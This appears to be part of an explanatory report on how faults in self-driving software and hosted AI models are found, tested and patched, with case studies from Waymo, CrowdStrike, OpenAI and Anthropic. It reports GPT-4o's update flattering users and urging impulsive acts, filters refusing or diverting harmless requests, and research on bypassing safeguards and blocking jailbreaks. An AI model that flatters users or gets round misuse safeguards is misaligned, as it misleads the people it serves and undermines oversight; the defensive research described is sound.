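Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, searched for dangerous scenes step by step. Their method runs a batch of scenes, scores each for danger (for example by the shortest time to a collision), discards the safest ones and replaces them with varied copies of the rest. If each round discards half the scenes, 20 rounds reach scenes with a probability of about one in a million. Multiplying the fractions kept in each round gives an estimate of how often the failure would occur in normal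 traffic.

Norden and colleagues applied their search method to OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance software for highways. They estimated one failure per 1,250 simulated miles and reported using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods need. They had no affiliation with Comma AI, so their test of the driving software was independent, but they were evaluating their own search method.

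The failure rate is hard to apply to real roads. OpenPilot had driven more than 10 million miles by then, which at that rate would mean some 8,000 failures, yet according to the same paper there was a lack of publicly discussed incidents. Attentive drivers, whom OpenPilot requires to supervise it, may have kept most failures from becoming incidents, or the simulated traffic may have been harsher than real traffic.

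This kind of search also finds only what its score measures. A search for short times to collision would miss a Waymo car driving slowly past a school bus when nobody is in the car's path, unless someone had already thought to count passing an extended stop arm as a failure. It would also miss a pickup towed backwards if the traffic model contained no such vehicle.

### Automated repair

Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, combined the search for failures with their repair. Their program describes the system's design by adjustable numbers x and the conditions it might meet by numbers y. A cost J(x, y) measures how badly the design performs in those conditions. The program selects conditions with a probability proportional to

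p(y) · e^J(x, y)

where p(y) is how likely the conditions are to occur. This favours conditions that are both plausible and harmful. The program then looks for designs with a low average cost across the failures it has found, picks the best one and searches for failures again. It has to repeat the search because a changed design fails in different conditions from the old one, which is the problem of regressions in another form.

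Dawson and Fan tested the program in simulation on groups of robots, power grids, an aircraft's ground-collision system and a robot arm pushing objects. They checked designs against 100,000 randomly chosen conditions. On drone formations and power grids, two older methods seemed to have repaired every failure they had predicted, but many of the random tests still ended badly. A repair can therefore pass every test its own search produced and still be incomplete.

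Methods that used gradients from the simulator produced designs with up to ten times lower cost than methods without gradients, and needed as few as half the iterations. Computing the gradients typically doubled or tripled the running time, so the improvement in the designs is clearer than the gain in speed. The repaired power-grid designs coped much better with bad conditions but cost more in the best case. In a test with a real robot arm, the original controller knocked over a bottle, while the repaired one pushed it without tipping it over.

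These results are promising for small controllers. The neural networks for the aircraft and the robot arm had roughly 1,800 and 1,200 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the networks that interpret a robotaxi's cameras have. Dawson and Fan acknowledge that their method can predict only failures that the simulator models, and that it needs an estimate of how likely each condition is. Developers usually have neither a simulator that models an unforeseen situation nor an estimate of how likely it is.

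Generative driving simulators could fill part of that gap. These neural networks learn from recordings to produce new camera images and laser readings. Engineers could use one to show the bus on East Oltorf Street at dusk, in rain or with different lights, without modelling each object by hand. But these simulators are also trained on few examples of rare scenes, and one trained on the same fleet's recordings may lack the same scenes as the driving software. Engineers could also end up repairing a fault that exists only in the generated images.

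Language models that interpret images could help engineers sort incidents and search fleet data. An engineer could ask for every recording in which a car passes an extended stop arm, without first building a detector for it. The model would need the images, because from the written log alone it would probably have classed the January event as a correct decision. If a model suggests a root cause, engineers still have to test it by changing the suspected factor in a replay.

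Faster diagnosis would have shortened the 56-day school-bus repair by about half at most. Finding the cause and writing the correction took no more than 29 days in October 2025. Noticing the failures, preparing the release and installing it took the other 27 days or more.

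## Testing a fix and releasing it in stages

A fix that works on one recording may fail on another street or break behaviour that was correct. Engineers therefore test it in steps that become slower and more realistic. Bhattacharjee and Shi describe the usual order in *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (2025): automatic code checks, replays of recorded drives, simulation and track tests, and finally trials in a small group of closely watched cars on public roads.

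### Tests before release

Replaying recorded failures is the quickest way to test a fix because the recordings already exist, but a few successful replays leave much uncertainty. Suppose Waymo's correction handled all 12 of the school-bus scenes that had led to citations. Even if those 12 were a random sample of the scenes that trigger the fault, the correction could still fail in up to 22% of such scenes, at 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is larger because engineers may have used those recordings to write the correction.

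Simulation adds variety to testing, because engineers can change the bus, the weather and the traffic thousands of times overnight. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). But engineers will not find a fault in anything the simulator leaves out. For example, Bhattacharjee and Shi point out that a new network for classifying pedestrians might alter the timing of messages to the planning software, and so the car's path. A simulator that runs on data-centre computers could miss that change in timing.

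On a closed course, engineers can test the car's own sensors, computers and brakes, and repeat an encounter as often as they like. But the course has little traffic and few surprises, which limited what Waymo could learn from its school-bus tests in the Austin parking lot.

In supervised driving, the new software drives in real traffic with a specialist behind the wheel, who takes over when the car seems about to make a mistake. This protects the public, but engineers then have to work out what the car would have done otherwise. Developers sometimes cite a fall in takeovers as a sign of progress. Zhao and colleagues consider that trend useful for planning but unsuitable for supporting safety claims.

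### The rule of three

Test drives also take a long time to produce evidence about rare faults. If a fault causes r failures per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is 3. After n miles without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than

3/n

The school-bus fault led to one citation per 1.2 million miles. By the statistical rule of three, the fleet would have to drive about 3.6 million miles without such a failure to show any improvement. Showing that the fault had become ten times rarer would take 36 million miles without a failure, or 18 weeks at the fleet's two million miles a week.

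These figures are minimums because they assume no failures during the test. After one failure the bound rises from 3/n to 4.7/n, and after two to 6.3/n. To have a good chance of passing, the fix also has to make the fault much rarer than the test is meant to show. If it made the fault exactly ten times rarer, the cars would have a 74% chance of completing 3.6 million miles without a failure, but only a 5% chance of completing 36 million. For a good chance of passing the longer test, the fix would have to make the fault about a hundred times rarer.

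Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, to work out how far automated cars would have to drive to prove they are as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the proof would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same cars. Injuries and reported crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one could be enough to show that automated cars are as safe on those measures.

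The table compares these distances with how far different fleets can drive. Each test car in it covers 93 miles a day, far less than the 600 that Kalra and Paddock assumed.

| Claim | Miles without a failure | 100 test cars | Fleet driving 2 million miles a week | Fleet driving 6 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School-bus fault is rarer than before | 3.6 million | 13 months | 13 days | 4 days |
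| School-bus fault is ten times rarer | 36 million | 11 years | 18 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Fatal crashes are no more common than with human drivers | 275 million | 81 years | 2.6 years | 46 weeks |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove a vehicle is safe by test driving alone before they release it. Google had 55 test cars at the time, and fleets have since grown much larger. At FutureSearch's estimate of six million miles a week for late 2026, Waymo would pass 275 million miles in less than a year. But Waymo drives those miles after release, with passengers on board and on a succession of software versions, so engineers still can't use them to determine in advance whether the next version is safe.

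### Counting what engineers already know

Engineers do not start from complete ignorance. They know what they have changed, and they have seen the results of replays and simulations. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to include such knowledge without exaggerating it. The tester states a probability θ that the software already meets a demanding goal, a failure rate of g or less. To show that the rate is below a less demanding limit p, the method uses the most pessimistic set of beliefs that is consistent with this statement. If the software misses the goal, its failure rate is assumed to be right at the limit, where bad software is hardest to expose. For a final confidence of c, the number of clean miles needed is approximately

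ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − g)

In the paper's main example, the goal is a death rate one hundredth that of human drivers. A tester who is 90% confident before the test that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure, to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A tester who is only 10% confident needs 476 million miles.

The formula gives a similar spread for the school-bus fault. If engineers are 90% sure that their fix has made the fault a hundred times rarer, they need 0.9 million clean miles to show an improvement. If they are 50% sure, they need 3.6 million, the same as under the rule of three, and if they are 10% sure, they need 6.2 million. At two million miles a week, the test could take from three days to three weeks.

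θ is the weak point because the people who wrote the fix usually supply it. Similar failures followed two of Waymo's four completed repairs discussed earlier, so outsiders might reasonably set θ well below 90%. In December 2025, one of Zhao's co-authors complained in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that developers still claim great levels of safety from far too little evidence. The co-author added that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on what one could justify beforehand.

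Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much evidence carries over to a new release. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If testers are certain the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty, it needs about 19 million. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The new version can need more miles because testers had strong direct evidence about the old version's design, but have only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse.

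Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend small, frequent updates because large ones delay safety fixes and make regressions harder to trace. But if a fleet drives six million miles a week and changes its software every week, engineers can never use a version's own record to rule out a fault rarer than one per two million miles. Small updates are therefore better only if engineers can be nearly certain that each one has made nothing else worse. In hindsight, Waymo could not have been that certain about its new prediction method in August 2025.

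### When clean miles mislead

All these figures assume that the miles are independent and representative of the conditions the cars will meet later. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examined what happens if a tester doubts that they are independent. A long run without observed failures then raises confidence at first but may eventually lower it, because the run could result from tests that are too easy or failures that nobody notices, as well as from very reliable software.

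At two million miles a week, for example, Waymo's cars would drive four million miles over a two-week Christmas break. That is more than the rule of three requires, but they would meet hardly any stopped school buses because schools are closed. Counting encounters with stopped buses instead of miles avoids this problem. Suppose the fault appeared in one of every 100 encounters before the fix. Then 300 encounters without a failure would show an improvement, and 3,000 would show a tenfold one. A team with a few borrowed buses could arrange 300 encounters within days, but only on roads and in traffic that the team chose.

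### How a staged rollout works

Because tests before release leave so much uncertainty, developers install new software on a few vehicles first and widen the release if nothing goes wrong. Bhattacharjee and Shi describe a process with roughly these steps:

1. The developer combines the driving code, neural networks, maps and sensor settings that belong together into one package, and adds a digital signature that lets each car verify the sender.
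2. A small group of cars downloads the package into a spare section of storage while the old software continues to run.
3. Once a car is parked with enough charge, it checks the signature and whether the package suits its hardware, then switches to the new version.
4. Engineers compare the updated cars with the rest of the fleet, looking for differences in hard braking, computer restarts and other signs of trouble.
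5. If they find none, they extend the release to the rest of the city and then to other cities. If they do find a problem, they stop the release and return the updated cars to the old version.

Rollback is fast when the old version is still in the spare section, because the car only has to switch back. But a car with two sections can keep only one earlier version, so once another release overwrites it, the developer has to send the old software again. The old version may also be incompatible with a newer map, so the developer has to roll back every part of the package together. And if the new release was a repair, rolling it back restores the original fault.

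### What the first stage catches

Suppose 100 cars run a new release for 14 days and each drives 93 miles a day, for a total of 130,200 miles. If cars normally brake hard once per 1,000 miles, engineers would expect about 130 hard-braking events. A count 25% higher would be nearly three standard deviations above normal, enough to prompt a closer look.

A fault as rare as the school-bus one would probably go unseen. The expected number of failures is 130,200 divided by 1.2 million, or 0.11, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.11), about 10%. If engineers recognise only one failure in four, their chance of catching the fault falls below 3%.

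| First stage, running for 14 days | Miles | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cars at 93 miles a day | 130,000 | 10% |
| 100 cars at 190 miles a day | 266,000 | 20% |
| 500 cars at 93 miles a day | 651,000 | 42% |
| 1,000 cars at 93 miles a day | 1.3 million | 66% |
| 2,765 cars at 93 miles a day | 3.6 million | 95% |

The last row is 90% of the 3,067 cars in the school-bus recall, which is far too many for a cautious first stage. Waymo may have run into this limit. Most of the fleet received the faulty release only in mid-September 2025, about four weeks after its date, and the first known failure followed soon after. If a tenth of the cars had run it during those four weeks, there would have been about a 50% chance of no failure. Waymo has not published how many cars had the release before mid-September.

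Larger fleets make staged rollout more effective. One per cent of a million vehicles is 10,000 cars, which would drive 3.6 million miles in just under four days. If the release contained a fault like the school-bus one, these cars would have about three failures in that time, compared with 78 a day if every vehicle had received the release at once. Staging can therefore keep the harm from newly introduced faults roughly constant as the fleet grows. It does not help with latent faults already in every copy, such as the one that let a car drive into deep water in San Antonio.

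Developers can also choose where the first cars drive. If the 100 cars stayed near schools at the start and end of the school day and met stopped buses 20 times as often as usual, the chance of at least one failure among them would rise from 10% to 89%. This works well for testing a fix, because engineers already know the trigger. To find unforeseen regressions, the first stage should instead cover as many different streets, hours and kinds of weather as possible.

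### Running the new software silently

In shadow mode, the new software runs in the car alongside the old software, which stays in control. The car records where the two versions would have acted differently. If Waymo had run its August 2025 release this way across the whole fleet, cars would sometimes have waited for a school bus while the new software planned to drive on. At the later citation rate, this would have happened about 1.7 times a week, without endangering any children. Engineers would still have had to find those cases among many harmless differences.

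Shadow mode needs spare computing power in every car. Like a replay, it also cannot show what would happen after the two versions diverge.

While an urgent fix is tested in shadow mode, the faulty software stays in control. Collecting 3.6 million failure-free miles in shadow mode means driving 3.6 million miles with the old fault, which would lead to about three more failures. Proving a tenfold improvement would lead to about 30. A larger fleet collects the miles sooner but has just as many failures. Shadow mode is therefore more useful for routine releases, when the old software has no known serious fault.

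### An update sent everywhere at once

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers without a staged rollout, and millions of them crashed. CrowdStrike detects attacks with a program called a sensor on each computer. It released new versions of the sensor in stages, starting with its own staff. It also sent small files of detection rules to counter new attacks, 10 to 12 times a day according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. These files did not go through the same stages.

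The fault had been in the sensor since February. As CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains, a new type of detection rule had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch caused no trouble as long as the rules accepted anything in the last field, but one of two rules released on 19 July required a specific value there. The sensor read past the end of its list in memory to get a 21st value, which crashed the whole computer.

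In the terms used for cars, this was a latent fault, and CrowdStrike's own update was the trigger. The tests had missed it because every rule in them accepted anything in the 21st field. The program that checked new rules before release was written on the wrong assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike had also relied partly on having released four rules of this type in March and April without trouble, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Those four were not a fair sample, because none had used the 21st field. Even if they had been, four successes would be compatible with a 53% chance of failure the next time.

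The update went out at 04:09 UTC, and CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27. By then it had affected about 8.5 million devices, Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

Withdrawing the update protected only the computers that had not yet received it. The others had the faulty file on their disks, and the sensor loads early when Windows starts, so a computer could crash again before it downloaded the corrected version. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) advised administrators to restart each computer and, if it crashed again, to start it in safe mode and delete the file by hand. Computers with encrypted disks could also need a recovery key. Microsoft's tool, described in *KB5042429* (2024), automated much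 of this work, but administrators still had to start the affected computers from separate boot media.

More than 97% of Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). These figures compare all sensors, including those on computers that never crashed, with the week before, so the share of crashed computers that had recovered was probably lower. Correcting the update had taken just over an hour, but restoring the machines took more than a week.

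A staged rollout would almost certainly have prevented most of this. The faulty rule crashed computers soon after they received it, so an hour's trial on a few hundred of them would have been more than enough to reveal the fault. The case is strong evidence against sending any update everywhere at once, even a small data file, but it is little evidence of whether a staged rollout can catch a fault that appears once in 1.2 million miles.

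CrowdStrike has since added checks on the number of fields, both when it builds the sensor and when the sensor runs, and it now tests every new rule. SecurityWeek reported that Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike vice president, told a US House subcommittee that the company now releases new rules to larger and larger groups. Customers can also decide when and where to install them. A year after the failure, the sensor could detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode by itself, according to VentureBeat's *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity*. Robotaxis need a similar ability, because a car that cannot start its software may be blocking a street and unable to receive a correction.

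### Installing an update on every vehicle

The spare section of storage provides much of that protection. If the power fails during installation, the car can still start from the complete old version. It can also resume an interrupted download, and developers can shorten downloads by sending only what changed between versions.

Robotaxis cannot install critical updates while moving or carrying passengers, so operators usually wait until the cars return to a depot. Bhattacharjee and Shi expect updating a large fleet to take several days or weeks. Waymo took 12 days to deploy the school-bus hotfix and 13 to deploy the construction-zone update, which fits that estimate. But if most cars return to charge every day, the operator could finish in two or three days, so Waymo may have spent some of that time deliberately staging the release. Cars that have a poor connection or are under repair take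 longer. Changes that require engineers to realign a sensor need a workshop visit.

Private owners cause further delays. Two years after Tesla's Autopilot recall, more than 23,000 cars still lacked the fix. A manufacturer could disable an automated driving feature until the owner installs the update, but an offline car would not receive that instruction either.

Digital signatures prevent cars from installing software from an impostor. They do not guarantee that the software works, and a signature would not have helped with CrowdStrike's faulty update, which came from CrowdStrike itself. Signatures also make the developer's signing keys a valuable target, because an attacker who obtained them could send software to the whole fleet through the channel normally used for repairs.

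### Rules for updates

UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, sets rules for vehicle software updates in the European Union and other places that apply it. Manufacturers must have an approved update management system and track the software on each vehicle. If an update affects something the authorities have already approved, the manufacturer must contact them before releasing it. A vehicle must have enough power to complete an update. If the installation fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

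The United States does not apply this regulation. Manufacturers there can install a safety fix before reporting the recall, as Waymo did after the Phoenix collisions.

China tightened its rules on over-the-air vehicle updates in February 2025. Manufacturers must register updates with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology before sending them out, and may not use them to conceal defects that require a recall. A mandatory national standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496, has applied to new models since January 2026.

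Prior approval can catch careless changes, but the fault stays in the fleet until the fix is approved. Regulators could reduce this delay by letting manufacturers release urgent safety fixes immediately and reviewing them afterwards. Bhattacharjee and Shi describe another option that regulators and companies are exploring, which is to replace some physical tests with evidence from validated simulations. Neither change would reduce the number of real miles needed to measure a rare failure. Regulation 156 does not specify that number or the size of the first stage.

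### What can be made faster

Much of the delay between writing a fix and updating the last car comes from how the work is organised. Engineers can run replays and simulations in parallel on more computers, and operators can prepare cars to install updates every night. With automated tests and daily depot visits, the 18 days Waymo needed to release and install the school-bus hotfix might shrink to a few.

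The number of miles needed for statistical evidence is fixed, however, and a larger fleet can only drive them sooner.

For an urgent fix, it usually makes little sense to wait for that evidence before release. If Waymo had kept the school-bus hotfix on 100 cars for 14 days, it would have had a 10% chance of encountering a new fault as rare as the old one. In that time, the other 2,967 cars would have had about three more failures from the old fault. A day or two on the first 100 cars would reveal software crashes and other frequent problems. After that, a quick release is better unless engineers suspect that the fix has introduced a more dangerous fault than the one it removes. They can then measure the improvement on the updated fleet, which would take at least 13 days at two million miles a week.

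The operator of a million vehicles would have to repair them within about four hours to keep school-bus failures to 12, which leaves time for only a very short first stage. In four hours, 10,000 updated cars would drive about 155,000 miles and have a 12% chance of encountering a fault as rare as the school-bus one. The operator would learn whether the update stops cars from working, but would have to install it on the other 990,000 without knowing whether it had introduced another rare fault.

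## Patching AI models that run in data centres or on users' machines

A hosted language model runs on the developer's servers, and people reach it through an app or another program. When the developer changes the model, every user gets the change without downloading anything. In principle this takes minutes, whereas Waymo's installations took 12 days or more. But repairs of hosted models have taken days or weeks, mostly because developers were slow to notice a fault or find its cause.

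Those days matter because so many people use one model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A fault that seriously harmed one in a million of them each week would harm about 70 people a day.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

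According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they started a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The repair took five days in all, including about three to notice the fault.

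The update had passed OpenAI's tests. It did well on automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. No test before release measured flattery, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

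A bigger A/B test would probably have produced the same wrong result. OpenAI ran its test as a small staged rollout and judged it partly by whether users approved of the answers. People often approve of flattery, so a more flattering model could score better.

The cause resembles that of Waymo's school-bus fault. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiments that separate the effects of the changes.

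Three days after the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the only evidence was testers' impressions, and to ask volunteers to try some updates early. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, but it promised to announce such updates in future. Announcements could help users notice failures sooner, because users could connect odd answers with a recent update.

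### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes each of them.

From 5 August, Anthropic's servers sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to machines set up for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers accidentally raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

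On 25 August, Anthropic installed a wrong setting on servers that use Google's AI chips. Claude then put stray Thai or Chinese characters in some English answers and made obvious errors in some computer code. At about the same time, a change to how Claude selects each word exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for those chips. The fault sometimes made the software discard the most probable word.

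The routing fault affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would need to send about 45 requests to have a 30% chance of that happening at least once. But the errors were clustered, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

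Anthropic took weeks to diagnose the faults in Claude. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. By then the faults were producing different symptoms on different platforms. The company's standard tests missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with a routine change made that day.

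Failures were also harder to reproduce than in a car. Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not reported. Even when engineers had the right conversation, the same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and the compiler fault behaved differently when they switched on debugging tools.

An earlier repair had hidden the compiler fault. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround because its software sometimes dropped the most probable word. In August 2025 its engineers corrected what they took to be the root cause and removed the workaround, exposing the deeper fault. They eventually replaced the faulty calculation with an exact one that runs slightly less efficiently.

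Installation was not always quick either. Anthropic began installing the routing fix on 4 September and completed it on its own service and Google's cloud by 16 September, and on Amazon's by 18 September. Anthropic does not explain the delay, though few requests were still being misrouted on Google's and Amazon's platforms. On 12 September, Anthropic reported in its status notes, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had deployed mitigations for every fault and saw no ongoing issues, although its own service would not have the complete routing fix for another four days.

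### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code is an agent that reads, edits and runs code on a user's behalf. Part of it runs on the user's computer, so some corrections arrive as new versions of the software installed there. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that in March and April 2026 three changes made Claude Code's work worse but did not affect the hosted models it uses.

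One change lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Another contained an error that kept deleting the record of the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. The third was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

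A drop of three percentage points is hard to detect. If a model solves half of its test tasks, engineers need to test each version on about 2,200 tasks to distinguish that drop from chance, or somewhat fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

The deletion error got through code reviews and automated tests, and engineers needed more than a week to find its cause. InfoQ (2026) attributes part of the delay to staff using different versions of Claude Code from the public. It also reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had shifted from studying code first towards editing it straight away. Her files contained the kind of evidence that Anthropic's tests had missed.

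Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review. Opus 4.7 found the error when it had access to all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 missed it. This suggests that models could help engineers diagnose failures faster, although in this case the engineers already knew which changes to show them.

The table shows the number of days from the release that introduced or exposed each fault to the last reported fix. For the compiler fault, the last fix with a reported date is the rollback for the model Opus 3.

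| Fault | Introduced or exposed | Last reported fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, flattery | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 |
| Claude, routing | 5 August 2025 | 18 September 2025 | 44 |
| Claude, stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Claude, compiler | 25 August 2025 | 12 September 2025 | 18 |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
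| Claude Code, length limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

The median is 15 days, while Waymo's four completed repairs took between 32 and 182 days. The comparison probably makes repairs to language models look faster than they are, because the table includes only faults that users noticed and developers chose to write about, and omits subtle faults that nobody has traced.

### Quick measures and their side effects

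Rolling back to the previous version is the safest quick measure when a new release caused the failure, because developers already know how the old version behaves. However, they lose the new version's improvements, and a rollback cannot remove a fault that both versions share.

Changing the system prompt is faster still and needs no retraining. But the new instruction applies to every conversation, including those where nothing was wrong, and it can damage unrelated work, as two sentences setting length limits did in Claude Code.

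Developers can also add a filter, usually a smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The main model stays the same, so adding a filter cannot erase anything it has learned. However, filters require extra computing and block some harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a filter for Claude that raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the computing work. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refused 0.05% of requests in actual use, and its computing overhead was 3.5% of the previous generation's. The two refusal rates are not directly comparable, because the first counts conversations and the second counts requests. At a rate of 0.05%, a service with 100 million daily requests would refuse 50,000 a day.

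Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Amazon researchers then found a way around its safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew Fable 5 for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It had to add a filter that month while the model was out of service.

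The newsletter article *Grounded* puts the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and the withdrawal at 9:59 p.m. or earlier. It gets the weekday wrong, so its timings may also be unreliable. If they are right, switching off a hosted model took up to 4 hours and 38 minutes, longer than the four-hour limit for repairing a million cars. Some of that time was presumably spent reading the order and deciding how to comply.

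Access returned on 1 July with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags harmless programming requests more often than before. The 19-day gap is a poor measure of how long the engineering took, because Anthropic's executives also had to persuade federal agencies that the model was safe to restore (Jacobs, *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*).

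Anthropic argues that the danger was small because less capable models could find the same software weaknesses. It has proposed a common scale for rating such cases, based on how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many harmful tasks it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. These are sensible factors in deciding how fast to act, because they affect how many failures to expect and how much harm each would do, but a developer that scores its own model has an interest in a low score.

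A broad filter can also serve as an interim restriction. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. On 7 August, 59 days after the launch, it introduced a retrained filter that cut these diversions by about 85% in its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Until then, people asking about their lab results often got answers from the weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or diverted them to the other model.

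### Blocking new misuse after a few examples

People who want to misuse a language model search for its weaknesses and share what they find, so its failure rate can jump within hours of a discovery. Self-driving cars, by contrast, encounter a towed pickup that they misjudge by chance.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a filter can learn to block a new kind of misuse from very few examples. They gave the defences a few successful attempts with each of six known methods of getting around a model's safeguards. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per method, aimed at different harmful goals. The most effective of the five defences was a filter trained on these imitations and ordinary requests.

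After the filter was given one example of each method, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attempts with the same methods, and by a factor of more than 15 for unfamiliar variants. Across both groups, about 12% of attempts succeeded when the filter learned only from the original examples, and adding the imitations lowered this to about 1.3%.

At a 1.3% success rate, a person who made 53 independent attempts would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once. A developer can make this harder by closing the accounts of people who keep trying. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but that result may be too favourable because the training and test requests came from the same collection.

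Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer can recognise successful misuse afterwards, and they acknowledge that people who know how the defence works may find ways around it. Any repair begins only after a first failure, and they warn that rapid response may be inadequate where one harmful answer can do great damage.

Later researchers also tried to automate the detection of new attacks. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built a filter that flags requests unlike its training data and then updates a small part of itself. It reached its best defence against a new attack method after a median of two update steps, although one method took 38.

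Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a gap in that approach when they tested AdaptiveGuard on six new threats in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. Its detector never flagged two of them, both kinds of misinformation, because the harmful text looked ordinary. Waymo's software had the same weakness around school buses.

Their own system updates a commercial filter made by Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. After staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, language models write about 4,000 training examples, and the system retrains the filter on these and all earlier data. This took 16 to 24 hours per threat, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception involved a language with little training data, and staff took over after the system failed twice.

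These times start when staff confirm a threat, so they exclude the time taken to notice it, and they do not seem to include the final release review. The system handles only single requests or exchanges, so it cannot catch harm that builds up over a long conversation. It can also release a new filter that scores up to five points worse on an earlier threat, on a 100-point scale that combines missed threats and false alarms. Most of the evidence comes from the team that built the system, though the team has published test sets that others can use.

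Ming and colleagues deliberately kept the human confirmation. Without it, an attacker could flood the system with misleading examples and teach the filter to block harmless requests or ignore harmful ones.

### Copies and actions that no patch can reach

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. If they later find a fault, they can publish a corrected version, but the old file keeps working on every computer that has it. Other people may have modified it and passed it on. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that OpenAI could not have rolled back GPT-4o's flattery if the model had been open.

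The developer of a downloaded model usually cannot count or update the copies that still lack a repair, so the repair may never be complete. Tesla, by contrast, knows how many cars still lack its Autopilot remedy.

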